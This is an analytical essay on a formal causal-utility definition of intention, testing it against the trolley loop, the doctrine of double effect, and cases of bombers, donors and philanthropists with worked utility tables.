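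Additivity matters because an effect that is unwelcome by itself may be welcome in combination with another. Suppose someone adds lemon juice and sugar to a glass of water. Plain water is worth 0 to her, sour water −1, sweet water 1 and lemonade 5. Leaving the water alone would be as good as making lemonade only if the water would become both sour and sweet anyway. She therefore intends the sourness under the definition, which is the correct result. The restriction to one alternative keeps the word "unwelcome" clear, since one death is unwelcome compared with none but welcome compared with two.

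Ward and colleagues prove a related result about graphs. In their framework, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of causal arrows runs from the decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob does not care about the car, no such path exists, so the theorem implies that he did not destroy it intentionally. But if he is sorry about it, the car does affect his utility, and the graph alone is not enough to rule out intention, because one also has to know that losing the car lowers his utility.

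### The loop

The difference between side effects and means matters most for the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. The usual versions also require the good to be proportionate to the harm. To serve this doctrine, a definition of intention must count unwelcome means as intended, but not unwelcome side effects.

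The standard test is Judith Jarvis Thomson's loop case. The side track curves back and rejoins the main track ahead of the five people, so diverting the trolley would not save them by itself. A man is on the loop, and the trolley will stop when it hits him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the variables TH (the trolley hits the man), D (he dies) and TS (the trolley stops before it reaches the five). Pulling the lever causes the trolley to hit the man, and the equations D = TH and TS = TH mean that the hit both kills him and stops the trolley.

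They give no figures. With −1 for each death and −0.1 for pulling the lever, pulling is worth −1.1.

| Effects granted | What happens if he leaves the lever | Utility | At least −1.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the five die, the man lives | −5 | no |
| TH | the trolley hits and kills the man, then stops | −1 | yes |
| D | the man dies of something else, and so do the five | −6 | no |
| TS | the trolley stops and everyone lives | 0 | yes |

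So {TH} and {TS} are both minimal sets. Every larger set contains one of them and is therefore not minimal, so D is in no minimal set. The bystander intends to affect whether the trolley hits the man and whether it stops, but not whether the man dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same conclusion.

The hit is as unwelcome as the death, because the death comes with it. But the hit fails the first condition of the general result, since the trolley's stopping depends on it. If the hit were going to happen anyway, the trolley would stop and the five would live, so the bystander would have no further reason to pull the lever. The bystander therefore intends the hit. Similarly, Ashton's plane owner intends the bomb on board and the explosion as well as the payout, because each leads to the payout.

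If pulling the lever takes no effort, pulling has a utility of −1, and so does not pulling if we assume the man is hit anyway. The full version still counts the hit as intended, but the conference version does not, because it requires a strict inequality. It would be odd if the bystander's intention to hit the man depended on how hard the lever was to pull, since he needs the man's body just as much either way.

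The full version has a similar weakness when the action itself has a small positive value. Suppose the bystander enjoys pulling levers and gets 0.1 from it. Pulling is now worth −0.9, while leaving the lever alone with the hit granted is worth −1, so here too the hit no longer counts as intended. Adding a separate variable for the enjoyment solves this. Granting both the hit and the enjoyment raises the value of leaving the lever alone to −0.9, and granting only one of them is not enough, so he intends both.

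A more serious problem arises when the harmful means is not needed. Suppose a buffer on the loop behind the man would have stopped the trolley if he had not been there. The bystander would then have preferred to pull the lever with the loop empty, and most people would surely call the hit a side effect. But the trolley still stops when the hit is granted, so leaving the lever is still worth −1 and {TH} is still a minimal set. The formula tests only whether the hit would be enough to save the five, but it should also matter whether the bystander's plan relies on the hit. Ward and colleagues' definition keeps the granting step and gives the same answer.

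### The man who plans to kill ten

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also consider a bystander who knows that the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. The track no longer loops, so hitting the man doesn't help save the five, but his death saves the ten. They conclude that a bystander who pulls the lever intends both to kill the man and to save the five. With the same figures as before, pulling the lever has a utility of −1.1.

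| Effects granted | Who dies if he leaves the lever | Utility | At least −1.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the five and the ten | −15 | no |
| survival of the five | the ten | −10 | no |
| death of the man | the man and the five | −6 | no |
| both | the man | −1 | yes |

Neither effect is enough alone, but together they form a minimal set. The survival of the five and the survival of the ten form another. The man's death has become a means, and the bystander intends it along with saving the five.

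This depends on how many people the man plans to kill. If he plans to kill one and the five would survive anyway, leaving the lever up has a utility of −1. That is better than the −1.1 for pulling it, so the bystander does not intend the man's death. If the man plans to kill two, leaving the lever up has a utility of −2, which is worse than pulling it, so the bystander does intend his death. The bystander intends the death only if he would have pulled the lever to bring it about even with the five already safe.

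Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this the desired result, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to apply the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among its standard illustrations the claim that one may not kill a person merely because one knows he is plotting to kill. So a bystander who pulls the lever without knowing of the plot causes a permissible side effect, while one who knows of it, and knows that he is saving fifteen people rather than five, may be doing something forbidden. The second bystander could object that he was thinking only of the five and that saving the others was a bonus. The definition cannot take this into account, because it depends on what he prefers, not on which of his preferences he acted on.

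### The student who wants the grades and the job

In the loop case, the agent wants only the end. Sander Beckers, who works on formal theories of causation, suggested a case to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner in which the agent wants both the means and the end. A student who studies will get good grades, which will get her a job. Studying itself has a utility of −1, and the grades and the job have a utility of 10 each, so the total utility is 19 if she studies and 0 if she doesn't.

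If she were guaranteed good grades, she would also get the job, and not studying would be worth 20. If she were guaranteed only the job, not studying would be worth 10, because she would still have poor grades. The only minimal set is {grades}. By the definition, she intends to get good grades but not to get a job, even though the job alone would have been reason enough to study.

The source of the trouble is easier to see with letters. Let the means be worth x in itself, the end y, and let the action cost c, so that the action is worth x + y − c and doing nothing is worth 0. Granting the means brings the end with it and is worth x + y, which is always enough if c is not negative. Granting the end alone is worth y, which is enough only if

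$$y \ge x + y - c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad x \le c.$$

So the end counts as intended only if the means is worth no more in itself than the action costs. An unwelcome means always meets this condition, because x is negative, so the loop causes no difficulty. For the student, x is 10 and c is 1. If she found studying so tedious that it cost her 12, she would still gain 8 by it, and granting her the job alone would be enough to change her choice. The definition therefore wrongly implies that a student who hates studying intends to get a job by it, while one who finds it easy does not.

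Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner respond by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. The value of 10 now attaches to that feeling, and the grades have no value of their own. Granting either the feeling or the job alone is worth 10, and granting both is worth 20. The feeling and the job together form one minimal set, {grades} is another, and she intends all three.

The repair works if the feeling is what she values. If only part of the 10 belongs to the feeling and the grades themselves keep a value of g, then granting her the feeling and the job is worth 20 − g, against 19 for studying. The job therefore counts as intended only if g is at most 1. By the definition, a student who cares about having done well, and would not want the feeling if her grades were poor, still does not intend to get a job. One could instead read the new variable as a marker for whatever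 makes good grades worth having. But then it is only a formal device that one must remember to attach to every means the agent also likes, and nothing in the definition shows when it is missing.

### How finely to divide events

The loop verdict also depends on the choice of variables. If we treat the hit and the death as a single variable, only D and TS remain, with TS = D. Granting D now stops the trolley, so leaving the lever is worth −1 and {D} is a minimal set. The bystander therefore intends the man's death, even though the trolley, the man and the bystander's preferences are the same as before.

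Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the merged model is appropriate for someone who cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him. This does not quite fit their own formula. With separate variables, the calculation never includes a hit without a death, because the death follows whenever we fix the hit. The death counts as unintended because of the reverse case, in which the man dies without being hit and the trolley runs on. Someone who can't imagine the man surviving the hit can still easily imagine him dying of a heart attack. The merged variable has to stand for the trolley's killing the man rather than for his death as such, since his having a heart attack would not stop the trolley.

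Writers on double effect call this difficulty the problem of closeness. Philippa Foot described explorers who are trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth and blast him out with dynamite. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to plead that they meant only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect. But if "he is blown to pieces" and "he dies" are separate variables, and only the first clears the exit, then the general result implies that the explorers did not intend his death.

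In *Morality and Consequences* (1980), Jonathan Bennett gave the problem a more disturbing form. The usual view is that a terror bomber, who bombs civilians to break the enemy's will, intends their deaths, while a bomber who attacks a munitions factory and foresees the same number of deaths does not. Bennett objected that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. His plan would work just as well if they then came back to life. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, notes that many of the acts the doctrine traditionally forbids can be redescribed this way, so that the agent intends only a harmless effect and the harm closely accompanies it.

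Whether Definition 4.4 agrees with Bennett here depends on the causal order. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the bomber, the deaths −10 and the flight −1, so bombing is worth 89. Suppose also that the civilians look dead because they are dead. If they would die even without the bombing, their deaths would still produce the appearance and the victory, so not bombing would be worth 90. The bomber therefore intends the deaths, even if he does not need them to be permanent. This result changes only if the blast produces the appearance directly, so that people would have looked dead whether or not it killed them. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War*, a 2023 paper, describes a "sophisticated" terror bomber for whom the deaths are side effects of making people appear dead. That example requires a causal structure like this one.

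Under this definition, the argument in *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) therefore depends on what the bomber in fact believes.

Causal order also helps with a problem for the view that the deaths are too close to the appearance of death to be unintended. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) warns that the same reasoning may make killing in self-defence intentional, since the killing is just as close to incapacitating the attacker. In a causal model the two cases can differ. The defender intends the attacker's death if only that will stop him, but not if the blow that kills him also incapacitates him, because his death then contributes nothing to the defender's safety.

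This does not help with Foot's explorers, because their victim's death is a result of blowing him to pieces, not a means to it. Warren Quinn's version of double effect handles them better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further his purpose, and whether they are harmed through it. The harm itself need not be useful. This version excuses neither the explorers nor the bystander in the loop, who by the Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner definition intends the trolley to hit the man whether or not the death has its own variable. In the basic trolley case, the death is still a side effect.

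Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that intention, like causality and blameworthiness, is "very much model dependent". This describes their definition fairly but does not resolve the dispute about closeness. *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, an essay on the same problem, describes the task as properly discriminating closely related parts of an action, and choosing variables is the same task. Finer divisions favour the accused over the accuser. Someone has to choose how finely to divide the action before the calculation starts, and the agent's probabilities and utilities will not always settle that choice.

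### Kamm's view of the loop

The philosopher Frances Kamm denies that the bystander in the loop case has to intend the trolley to hit the man. She distinguishes acting *in order to* produce an effect from acting *because* the effect will occur. On her account, the bystander turns the trolley to get it away from the five. Turning it creates a new danger, that it will come round the loop and hit them from the other side, and he would not turn it unless the man's body were going to stop the trolley first. He therefore acts because the trolley will hit the man, but not in order to make it hit him. Kamm calls the resulting principle the doctrine of triple effect.

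In her everyday example, a host gives a party so that people can have fun. The host would not give it if she would be left with the mess, but she foresees that her guests will feel indebted and help to clean up. She does not give the party in order to make them feel indebted.

Definition 4.4 matches Kamm's view that the host of the party intends only the fun, not her guests' sense of debt. Suppose the fun is worth 5, being left with the mess −6, and the effort of inviting people −0.1. The party is worth 4.9 if the guests feel indebted and clear up, and −1.1 if they don't, so she would not give it without their sense of debt. However, that sense of debt would add nothing to an evening without a party, because there would be no mess to clear up, so it fails the definition's test for intention.

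In the loop case, the definition gives Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's verdict only because of their equation TS = TH, by which a hit stops the trolley whatever the position of the lever. Suppose we add a variable for the track, and the five survive only if the trolley is on the loop *and* hits the man. If we grant the hit but leave the trolley on the main track, the man and the five all die, for a total of −6. If we grant the diversion, the hit follows and the total is −1. The minimal sets are {diversion} and {survival of the five}. Neither contains the hit, which agrees with Kamm's verdict. The only change needed to get this result is to the equation, and many modellers would consider the new one more realistic.

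The definition gives Kamm's answer in the loop case, but for a different reason, so the result does not support her. The definition misses a means whenever it works only in combination with the earlier step that causes it. Suppose a gardener digs a pit so that groundwater will collect in it and form a pond. A pond requires both a pit and water, and the pit causes the water to collect. Granting the water alone leaves a wet patch on level ground, while granting the pit brings both the water and the pond. The water is therefore in no minimal set, so by the definition the gardener did not intend to affect whether water collected, which is plainly false.

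### Side effects in logics of intention

The side-effect problem also arises in logic. In a standard possible-worlds logic, an agent intends whatever is true in all the worlds where his intentions succeed. So a patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and knows that it will hurt, also intends the pain, because it occurs in every world where the tooth is filled. *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) reviews ways of blocking this inference and proposes a new one.

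Khaitovich and Özgün start from a theory by Beddor and Goldstein, who treat an intention as an answer to the question of what to do. The question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete solution the agent is considering, and he can intend only a whole or partial solution. For a dental patient, the question might be whether to have a filling, and how much it hurts is not part of the question. But the theory cannot distinguish between two statements that are true in exactly the same worlds, because they divide the worlds in the same way. Khaitovich and Özgün give the example of a citizen who intends to pay her taxes in a country where the monarch always spends the money on official ceremonies. Her taxes are paid in just those worlds where the monarch spends them on ceremonies, but she need not intend the ceremonies. To separate such statements, their logic also takes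 account of what each statement is about, which can differ even when both are true in the same worlds.

Definition 4.4 passes this test without any such addition. The ceremonies have their own variable and lead to nothing the citizen wants, so the definition does not count them as intended. It excludes the death in the loop for the same reason, even though the death occurs exactly when the hit does. Khaitovich and Özgün instead say that the citizen does not intend the ceremonies because she has no control over how the monarch spends her money. The bystander in the loop has as much control over the death as over the hit, but only the hit helps bring about what he wants.

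The definition does less well on another principle that Khaitovich and Özgün want to keep, though they acknowledge it is disputed. The principle is that someone who intends one thing and intends another should intend the two together. In the loop, {TH} and {TS} are separate minimal sets, and no minimal set contains both. Read literally, Definition 4.4 implies that the bystander intends to affect whether the trolley hits the man, and intends to affect whether it stops, but does not intend to affect the pair. One could fix this by counting him as intending to affect any collection of variables that each belong to some minimal set.

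## Actions done for several outcomes

Louis wants an inheritance, and his cousin Rufus stands in the way of it. Rufus is about to have lunch with a woman called Sibella, so Louis plants a bomb at their table that will kill them both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner tell this story in two versions to show why Definition 4.4 cannot simply test one outcome at a time. (This is not the Louis who ran over his uncle.)

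In one version, Louis gets a utility of 100 if Rufus dies and does not care what happens to Sibella. In the other, he wants them both dead, and each death is worth 50 to him. Going to jail is worth −200 in both. The paper doesn't give a probability of jail, but some of the results below depend on it. If Louis were certain to go to jail, planting the bomb would be worth −100 and he would not do it. Suppose instead that planting it carries a 10% risk of jail, whoever dies. The expected loss from jail is then 20, so planting the bomb is worth 80 in either version.

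The table shows what not planting the bomb would be worth if one or both of them were going to die anyway.

| Deaths granted | Only Rufus's death matters | Each death is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella | 0 | 50 |
| both | 100 | 100 |

When Louis cares only about Rufus's death, the simple test works. He would not have planted the bomb if Rufus was going to die anyway, because his utility would be 100 if he didn't plant it and 80 if he did. He would still have planted it if Sibella was going to die anyway, because his utility would be 0 if he didn't plant it and 80 if he did. So he intended to kill Rufus, and Sibella's death was a side effect.

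The simple test fails when each death is worth 50. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, because 80 is more than 50. If Sibella were about to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The test therefore implies that he intended neither death, although he wanted both and had no other reason to plant a bomb.

### Why the definition looks at larger sets

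Louis would leave the bomb at home only if both deaths were going to happen without it. The pair therefore passes clause (a), at 100 against 80, and it is a minimal set because no smaller set passes. An agent intends to affect every variable in a minimal set, so Louis intends to affect both whether Rufus dies and whether Sibella dies. This is why Definition 4.4 uses a set O′ that contains the outcome in question instead of testing the outcome by itself.

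Because the definition allows sets of several outcomes, it needs the minimality clause, (b), to avoid counting unintended outcomes as intended. The Louis who wants only Rufus dead would also leave the bomb at home if both Rufus and Sibella were going to die anyway, so the pair of deaths satisfies clause (a) for him too. Without clause (b), he would count as intending Sibella's death, and even as intending to affect the tablecloth, because any variable he doesn't care about can be added to a set that already satisfies clause (a). Clause (b) rules out these larger sets because Rufus's death satisfies clause (a) on its own.

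In the 2015 definition by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the minimal set is itself the intention. Their definition would give the same pair for the Louis who wants both deaths, but it leaves open whether someone who intends a pair of outcomes intends each of them. Under the 2018 definition, he intends each one, which matters when deciding whether Louis intended to kill Sibella.

### A rule for benefits that add up

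Whether one death is enough to make Louis give up the bomb depends on how much utility he loses by using it. A general rule follows from Definition 4.4 if the benefits are additive, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not derive it.

Suppose an action has several effects that the agent likes, and none of them leads to another. The only alternative is to do nothing, which costs nothing and brings none of the benefits. Let B be the total value of the benefits, and let c be the cost of the action, including any unwelcome side effects. The action is worth B − c. If we grant a set S of the benefits, with total value b(S), to doing nothing, clause (a) becomes

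$$b(S) \ge B - c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad B - b(S) \le c.$$

A set of benefits is enough if the benefits outside it do not outweigh the action's drawbacks. It is minimal if removing any benefit from it would make the excluded benefits outweigh those drawbacks. When the benefits are uncertain, the same rule applies to their expected values.

This gives a test for a single benefit. The agent intends it if and only if some selection of the other benefits, possibly empty, is worth at most c without it and more than c with it. To see why, start with such a selection and keep adding other benefits as long as the total stays at or below c. The benefits left out, including the one being tested, form a minimal set. Conversely, if a benefit belongs to a minimal set, the benefits outside that set are such a selection.

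In other words, some combination of the agent's reasons must be sufficient for acting when it includes the benefit, but not when the benefit is removed. This is the same idea as Wright's NESS test for causation, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Here the conditions are the agent's reasons, and they must be sufficient for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention the NESS test only when they discuss other authors, and they refer the reader to Halpern's criticism of it as a definition of causation.

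The rule does not cover the student from the previous section, who will get the job if they get good grades, or a philanthropist choosing between several programmes.

### Intending each death but not both

If the risk of jail rises to 30%, the expected cost of the bomb is 60 and planting it is worth only 40. If either Rufus or Sibella were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 50. Each death is now a minimal set on its own, so the pair is no longer minimal. Under the definition, Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies and intends to affect whether Sibella dies, but does not intend to affect the two together. The change comes at a risk of 25%, where the expected cost is 50.

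The definition seems to get this the wrong way round. At 10%, Louis would have planted the bomb for either death alone, yet the definition joins these two independent reasons. At 30%, it separates the deaths, even though neither is worth the risk to him without the other. This is because clause (a) concerns what would be enough to make him stop. If he needs both deaths as reasons, losing either one is enough.

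The effect is stranger with more victims. Suppose a terrorist's attack would kill a crowd of a hundred people. Each death is worth 1 to him and carrying out the attack lowers his utility by 5, so attacking is worth 95. If any ninety-five of the people were going to die anyway, staying at home would be worth just as much. The minimal sets are therefore all the groups of ninety-five. He intends to affect whether each person dies, and to affect any ninety-five of the deaths jointly, but not all hundred jointly.

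The loop case also produced two separate minimal sets, but there one was the means to the other. Louis at 30% has two ends, and neither death contributes to the other, so the result conflicts more plainly with the principle that separate intentions add up to a joint one. Khaitovich and Özgün report the objection that this principle pushes people towards "one enormous compound intention" covering everything they mean to do. That is a fair worry about someone with many unrelated projects, but it doesn't resolve the conflict in Louis's case, because he has a single plan that uses a single bomb.

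The fix suggested for the loop, which pools the variables from all the minimal sets, also works here. Louis then intends both deaths together at either level of risk, and the terrorist intends all hundred deaths.

### Reasons and welcome bonuses

An effect can fall outside every minimal set even if the agent likes it. Suppose Rufus's death is worth 70 to Louis and Sibella's is worth 30.

| Risk of jail | Expected cost | Value of planting the bomb | Minimal sets | Does he intend Sibella's death? |
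|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 80 | {Rufus, Sibella} | yes |
| 20% | 40 | 60 | {Rufus} | no |
| 40% | 80 | 20 | {Rufus} and {Sibella} | yes |

At 20%, Louis knows that the bomb will kill Sibella and is glad of it, but under the definition he does not intend her death. Ashton warns that a narrow definition of intent can label unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects, and a death that the killer welcomes is an extreme example.

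When an act has two benefits, the smaller one is a bonus exactly when the larger would have justified the act by itself and the smaller would not. This is true at 20%, where Rufus's death alone would have been worth the risk and Sibella's alone would not. At 10%, either death alone would have been worth the risk. At 40%, neither death alone would have been, but the two together would.

Each of these verdicts is reasonable on its own, and they come close to the ordinary distinction between a reason for acting and a welcome bonus. The combination is odd, though. Louis feels the same about Sibella in every case, yet better policing would turn her death from something he intends into a bonus, and even better policing would make it intended again.

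Suppose a man goes to a supermarket for food that is worth 10 units of utility to him, and he also collects loyalty points worth 1. If the supermarket is next door and the trip lowers his utility by 0.5, the definition implies that he intends to get the points. If it is across town and the trip lowers his utility by 5, the definition implies that he doesn't.

The best defence of this result is that the points alone would justify a trip next door but not a trip across town. If the man already had the food at home, he would make only the shorter trip to collect them. The points are therefore a sufficient reason for going next door but only a side benefit of crossing town, even though the points themselves are the same in both cases.

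The trouble with this defence is that many acts have almost no downside for the agent, and then nearly everything the agent likes about them counts as intended. Suppose a woman sees her neighbour collapse and calls an ambulance. Saving him is worth 100 to her, and the effort of calling is worth -0.1. She also knows that the siren will annoy a man upstairs whom she dislikes, which is worth 0.2 to her. Calling is worth 100.1 in total. Not calling would be worth 100 if her neighbour were going to recover anyway, and 100.2 if the man upstairs were also going to be annoyed. She would do better by not calling only if both outcomes were going to happen anyway, so by the definition she intends to affect whether the man upstairs is annoyed. Hardly anyone would agree that she called the ambulance partly to annoy him.

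The result is the same even if she would be too ashamed to waste an ambulance on a healthy man just to annoy someone. A defender might cite that shame as evidence that the figures are unrealistic, but Definition 4.4 compares the call she actually made, which her neighbour needed, with a world in which she doesn't call and he recovers anyway. Neither involves a needless call. It is reasonable to ask whether the annoyance alone would have justified calling, and the answer is no, but the formula tests this only if the utilities are additive.

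The thresholds also make intention depend on how likely an outcome is. Suppose again that each death is worth 50 to Louis and that he runs a 10% risk of jail, but that Sibella has only a 30% chance of turning up for lunch. The expected value of killing her falls to 15, which is less than the expected loss of 20 from planting the bomb, and planting it is worth 45 overall. If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 50, so {Rufus} is the only minimal set. Louis still wants Sibella dead as much as he wants Rufus dead, but under the definition he no longer intends to kill her. According to Ward and colleagues, one of Ashton's requirements for a legal definition of intent is that a result need only be foreseeable, not likely, for an agent to intend it directly, because people could otherwise commit speculative crimes freely. By that standard, the low chance of Sibella turning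 up should not rule out that Louis intends to kill her.

One could soften the thresholds by considering a range of costs instead of a single one. The shopper would make the trip at any cost below 11, and at all of those costs he intends to get the food. He intends to get the points only if the trip costs less than 1 or from 10 up to 11. This shows that the food is his main aim and the points are a minor addition, and it uses only the utilities that the definition already requires. It would also help with the case of the woman and the ambulance, because the annoyance would count as intended only in two very narrow ranges of cost.

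### The charity donor

Ward and colleagues use the example of a donor instead of a bomber to explain why larger sets of outcomes are needed. Alice has three reasons for giving money to charity: she cares about helping others, she likes her friends to think well of her, and she can deduct the gift from her taxes. None of these alone would be enough to make her give. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. Ward and colleagues conclude that she intends all three benefits, and that the newsletter is a side effect.

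No single benefit is enough for Alice to donate, whereas either death would have been enough for Louis to act at a 10% risk of jail. Under the additive rule, her three benefits never form one minimal set, because each is worth less than the donation costs and so at least one can always be left out. Suppose each benefit is worth 4. If the donation costs 5, donating is worth 7 and any two benefits form a minimal set. If it costs 10, donating is worth 2 and each benefit is a minimal set alone. In both cases she intends each of the three benefits, as Ward and colleagues say, but she does not intend all three jointly unless one adopts the repair.

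Testing outcomes one at a time fails when the agent has more reasons than he needs, because he would still act without the one being tested. This happens with Alice when the donation costs 5, since any two of the three benefits would be enough, and with Louis at a 10% risk. The simple test works when the agent needs every reason, as Alice does when the donation costs 10 and Louis does at a 30% risk. It therefore works for any two benefits of which neither is enough alone, so the reason Ward and colleagues give for introducing the larger sets, that a single reason may not be enough to make someone act, is not quite right.

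The conclusion also depends on how much Alice values each outcome, which the story leaves out. Suppose helping people is worth 8 to her, seeming good is worth 8, the deduction is worth 1, and the donation costs 10. She would still keep her money if donating brought only one of these benefits. But donating for all three is worth 7, and if she would get either of the larger benefits anyway, keeping the money is worth 8, so the deduction is in no minimal set. If donating brought only one of the larger benefits, she would keep the money with or without the deduction, and if it brought both, she would donate either way. Calling the deduction a bonus seems right here, so the definition does better on these figures than a blanket verdict that she intends all three outcomes.

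The definition does worse if Alice mildly likes the newsletter. Suppose the three main benefits are again worth 4 each and the newsletter is worth 0.5. If the donation costs 8.2, two main benefits are worth slightly less than the cost, but two plus the newsletter are worth more. Donating has a net value of 4.3, and one main benefit plus the newsletter is worth 4.5, so they form a minimal set. The definition therefore implies that Alice donates partly to get the newsletter, even though she gets all three main benefits and they are worth far more to her than the donation costs. If the donation costs 8.6, two main benefits plus the newsletter are worth less than the cost, and it implies that she no longer intends to get the newsletter. It is hard to believe that her reasons for giving differ between the two cases.

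## Which alternative actions are compared

Louis can plant his bomb or leave it at home, and Alice can donate or keep her money. When an agent has only two options, as Louis and Alice do, the reference set has to contain the one the agent did not take. With three or more, someone has to decide which of the others to include, and that decision can change what counts as intended.

### The 2015 account and the philanthropist

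The question of which alternatives to compare does not arise in the 2015 account by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. When they delete an outcome from the influence diagram, any available policy can become the new optimum, so they in effect compare the agent's choice with every alternative. The default action matters only because departing from it carries a small penalty.

The 2018 definition differs in three respects. It fixes outcomes instead of deleting them, its test is whether an alternative becomes at least as good rather than whether the optimal policy changes, and it considers only the alternatives in the reference set REF(a), which can differ from one action to another. In simple models, only the reference set matters much. If utilities are additive and no effect leads to another, then for each alternative, adding an effect to it changes the gap between the two actions by the same amount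 as deleting that effect from both. So if REF(a) contains every action except a, the two accounts can give different results only when actions tie.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the example of Daniel, a philanthropist, to explain why they wanted a smaller set. Programme 1 would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme has an overhead of 1. Programme 1 is therefore worth 8, programme 2 is worth 6 and doing nothing is worth 0. He chooses programme 1.

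| Effects of programme 1 granted | Programme 2 | Doing nothing | Is either at least 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0 | no |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 | yes, programme 2 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 | no |
| both | 8 | 9 | yes, both |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, {schools} is the only minimal set. Daniel then intends to affect the schools but not the clinics, although he pays for four clinics and values a clinic as much as a school. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, neither the schools nor the clinics are enough alone, and the minimal set is {schools, clinics}, so Daniel intends to affect both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this is the right answer.

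The 2015 account gives the answer they reject. Without the clinics, programme 1 is still the best option, with a value of 4 against 1 for programme 2. Without the schools, programme 2 is better, with 4 against 3 for programme 1. The penalty for departing from the default does not change these results, because both programmes incur it.

Even if doing nothing is the only alternative, the clinics do not always count as intended. If the overhead were 4.5, programme 1 would be worth 4.5. Doing nothing would be worth 5 if the schools were guaranteed anyway, but only 4 if the clinics were. The clinics would then be a welcome bonus, like Sibella's death when Louis runs a 20% risk of jail.

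### The rescuer and the job-seeker

The next example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner needs a larger reference set. A man can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to him, and either rescue has an overhead of 1. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, which he counts as −10.5. Saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5 in total and saving George is worth 9, so he saves George.

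When the alternative is doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If George were going to live anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is more than the 9 from saving him. Guaranteeing clean shoes would not change the value of doing nothing, because doing nothing would not have dirtied them. When the alternative is saving Tom and Jim, he intends both to save George and to keep his shoes clean. Saving the two would be worth 19 if it didn't ruin his shoes, and 18.5 if it did but George were going to live anyway. Either change would make it better than saving George, so {George} and {shoes} are both minimal sets.

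Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want the shoes to count, so they add what society views as the "moral" choice to the reference set. A set of all the other actions would already include that choice. They need the norm only because comparing the rescue with the default alone would leave that choice out.

In their third example, a man chooses between two jobs and not working. Both jobs pay $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and working has an overhead of 1. The job he takes also impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 3, while the other would please his parents, which is worth 2. The job he takes is therefore worth 7 in total, the other job 6, and not working 0.

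If the default is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Not working would be worth 5 if he got only the money, 3 if he got only her admiration, and 8 if he got both. If the default is the other job, because everyone expected him to take it, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. The other job already pays the same, so assuming he gets the money leaves its value at 6, while adding her admiration raises it to 9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner comment that the second comparison takes the $1,000 as given.

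A shortcut that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not state gives the minimal sets for any larger reference set. A set of effects passes clause (a) when at least one alternative becomes good enough, so one can find the minimal sets for each alternative separately, list them together, and cross out any set that contains another set on the list.

| Action chosen | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with the rival option | Compared with both |
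|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | {schools, clinics} | {schools} | {schools} |
| Saving George | {George} | {George}, {shoes} | {George}, {shoes} |
| First job | {money, girlfriend} | {girlfriend} | {girlfriend} |

Adding an alternative can therefore remove an intention or create one. In all three examples, the disputed effect is better than it would be under one alternative but no better than under the other. Four clinics are better than none but not better than five. The shoes are cleaner than they would be after the double rescue but no cleaner than if he had done nothing. The pay is better than it would be in unemployment but no better than in the other job.

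### Reasons for leaving alternatives out

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the reference set might seem to leave room for "rather ad hoc choices", and they offer several reasons for restricting it. One is computational, since an agent may have a great many actions available. This is not very persuasive, because each extra action adds only one comparison for each set of outcomes, whereas each extra outcome doubles the number of sets. The number of actions becomes a problem when each action is a whole strategy, since ten yes-or-no decisions in a row allow 1,024 strategies. But limited computing time would at most justify approximating the answer that the full set of actions gives, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that answer is wrong in Daniel's case.

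Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's other reasons are that people often compare what they are doing with doing nothing, or with what everyone expects of them, and that society may regard some further option as the moral one. More generally, they expect the set to contain the actions that are appropriate from various viewpoints, such as the cheapest action for someone who wants to minimise costs and the socially optimal action.

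A stronger reason comes from cases where the agent does very little. Suppose a man spends Sunday on his sofa, which is worth 0 to him. He could have run a marathon, with 3 for pride and −20 for pain, or swum in a cold lake, with 1 for fun and −4 for the cold. Without the pain, the marathon would be worth 3, and without the cold, the swim would be worth 1. If the reference set contains everything he could have done, the definition implies that he is sitting on the sofa in order to avoid the pain of a marathon and the cold of the lake, and likewise for every other unpleasant pastime. That description makes sense only if he had been considering a run or a swim.

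If sitting on the sofa is the default, the default cannot serve as the comparison. If one compared the man's action only with itself, he would intend to affect nothing in either version of the definition. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's explanation, that clause (a) would fail for every set of outcomes, fits only the strict inequality of the conference version.)

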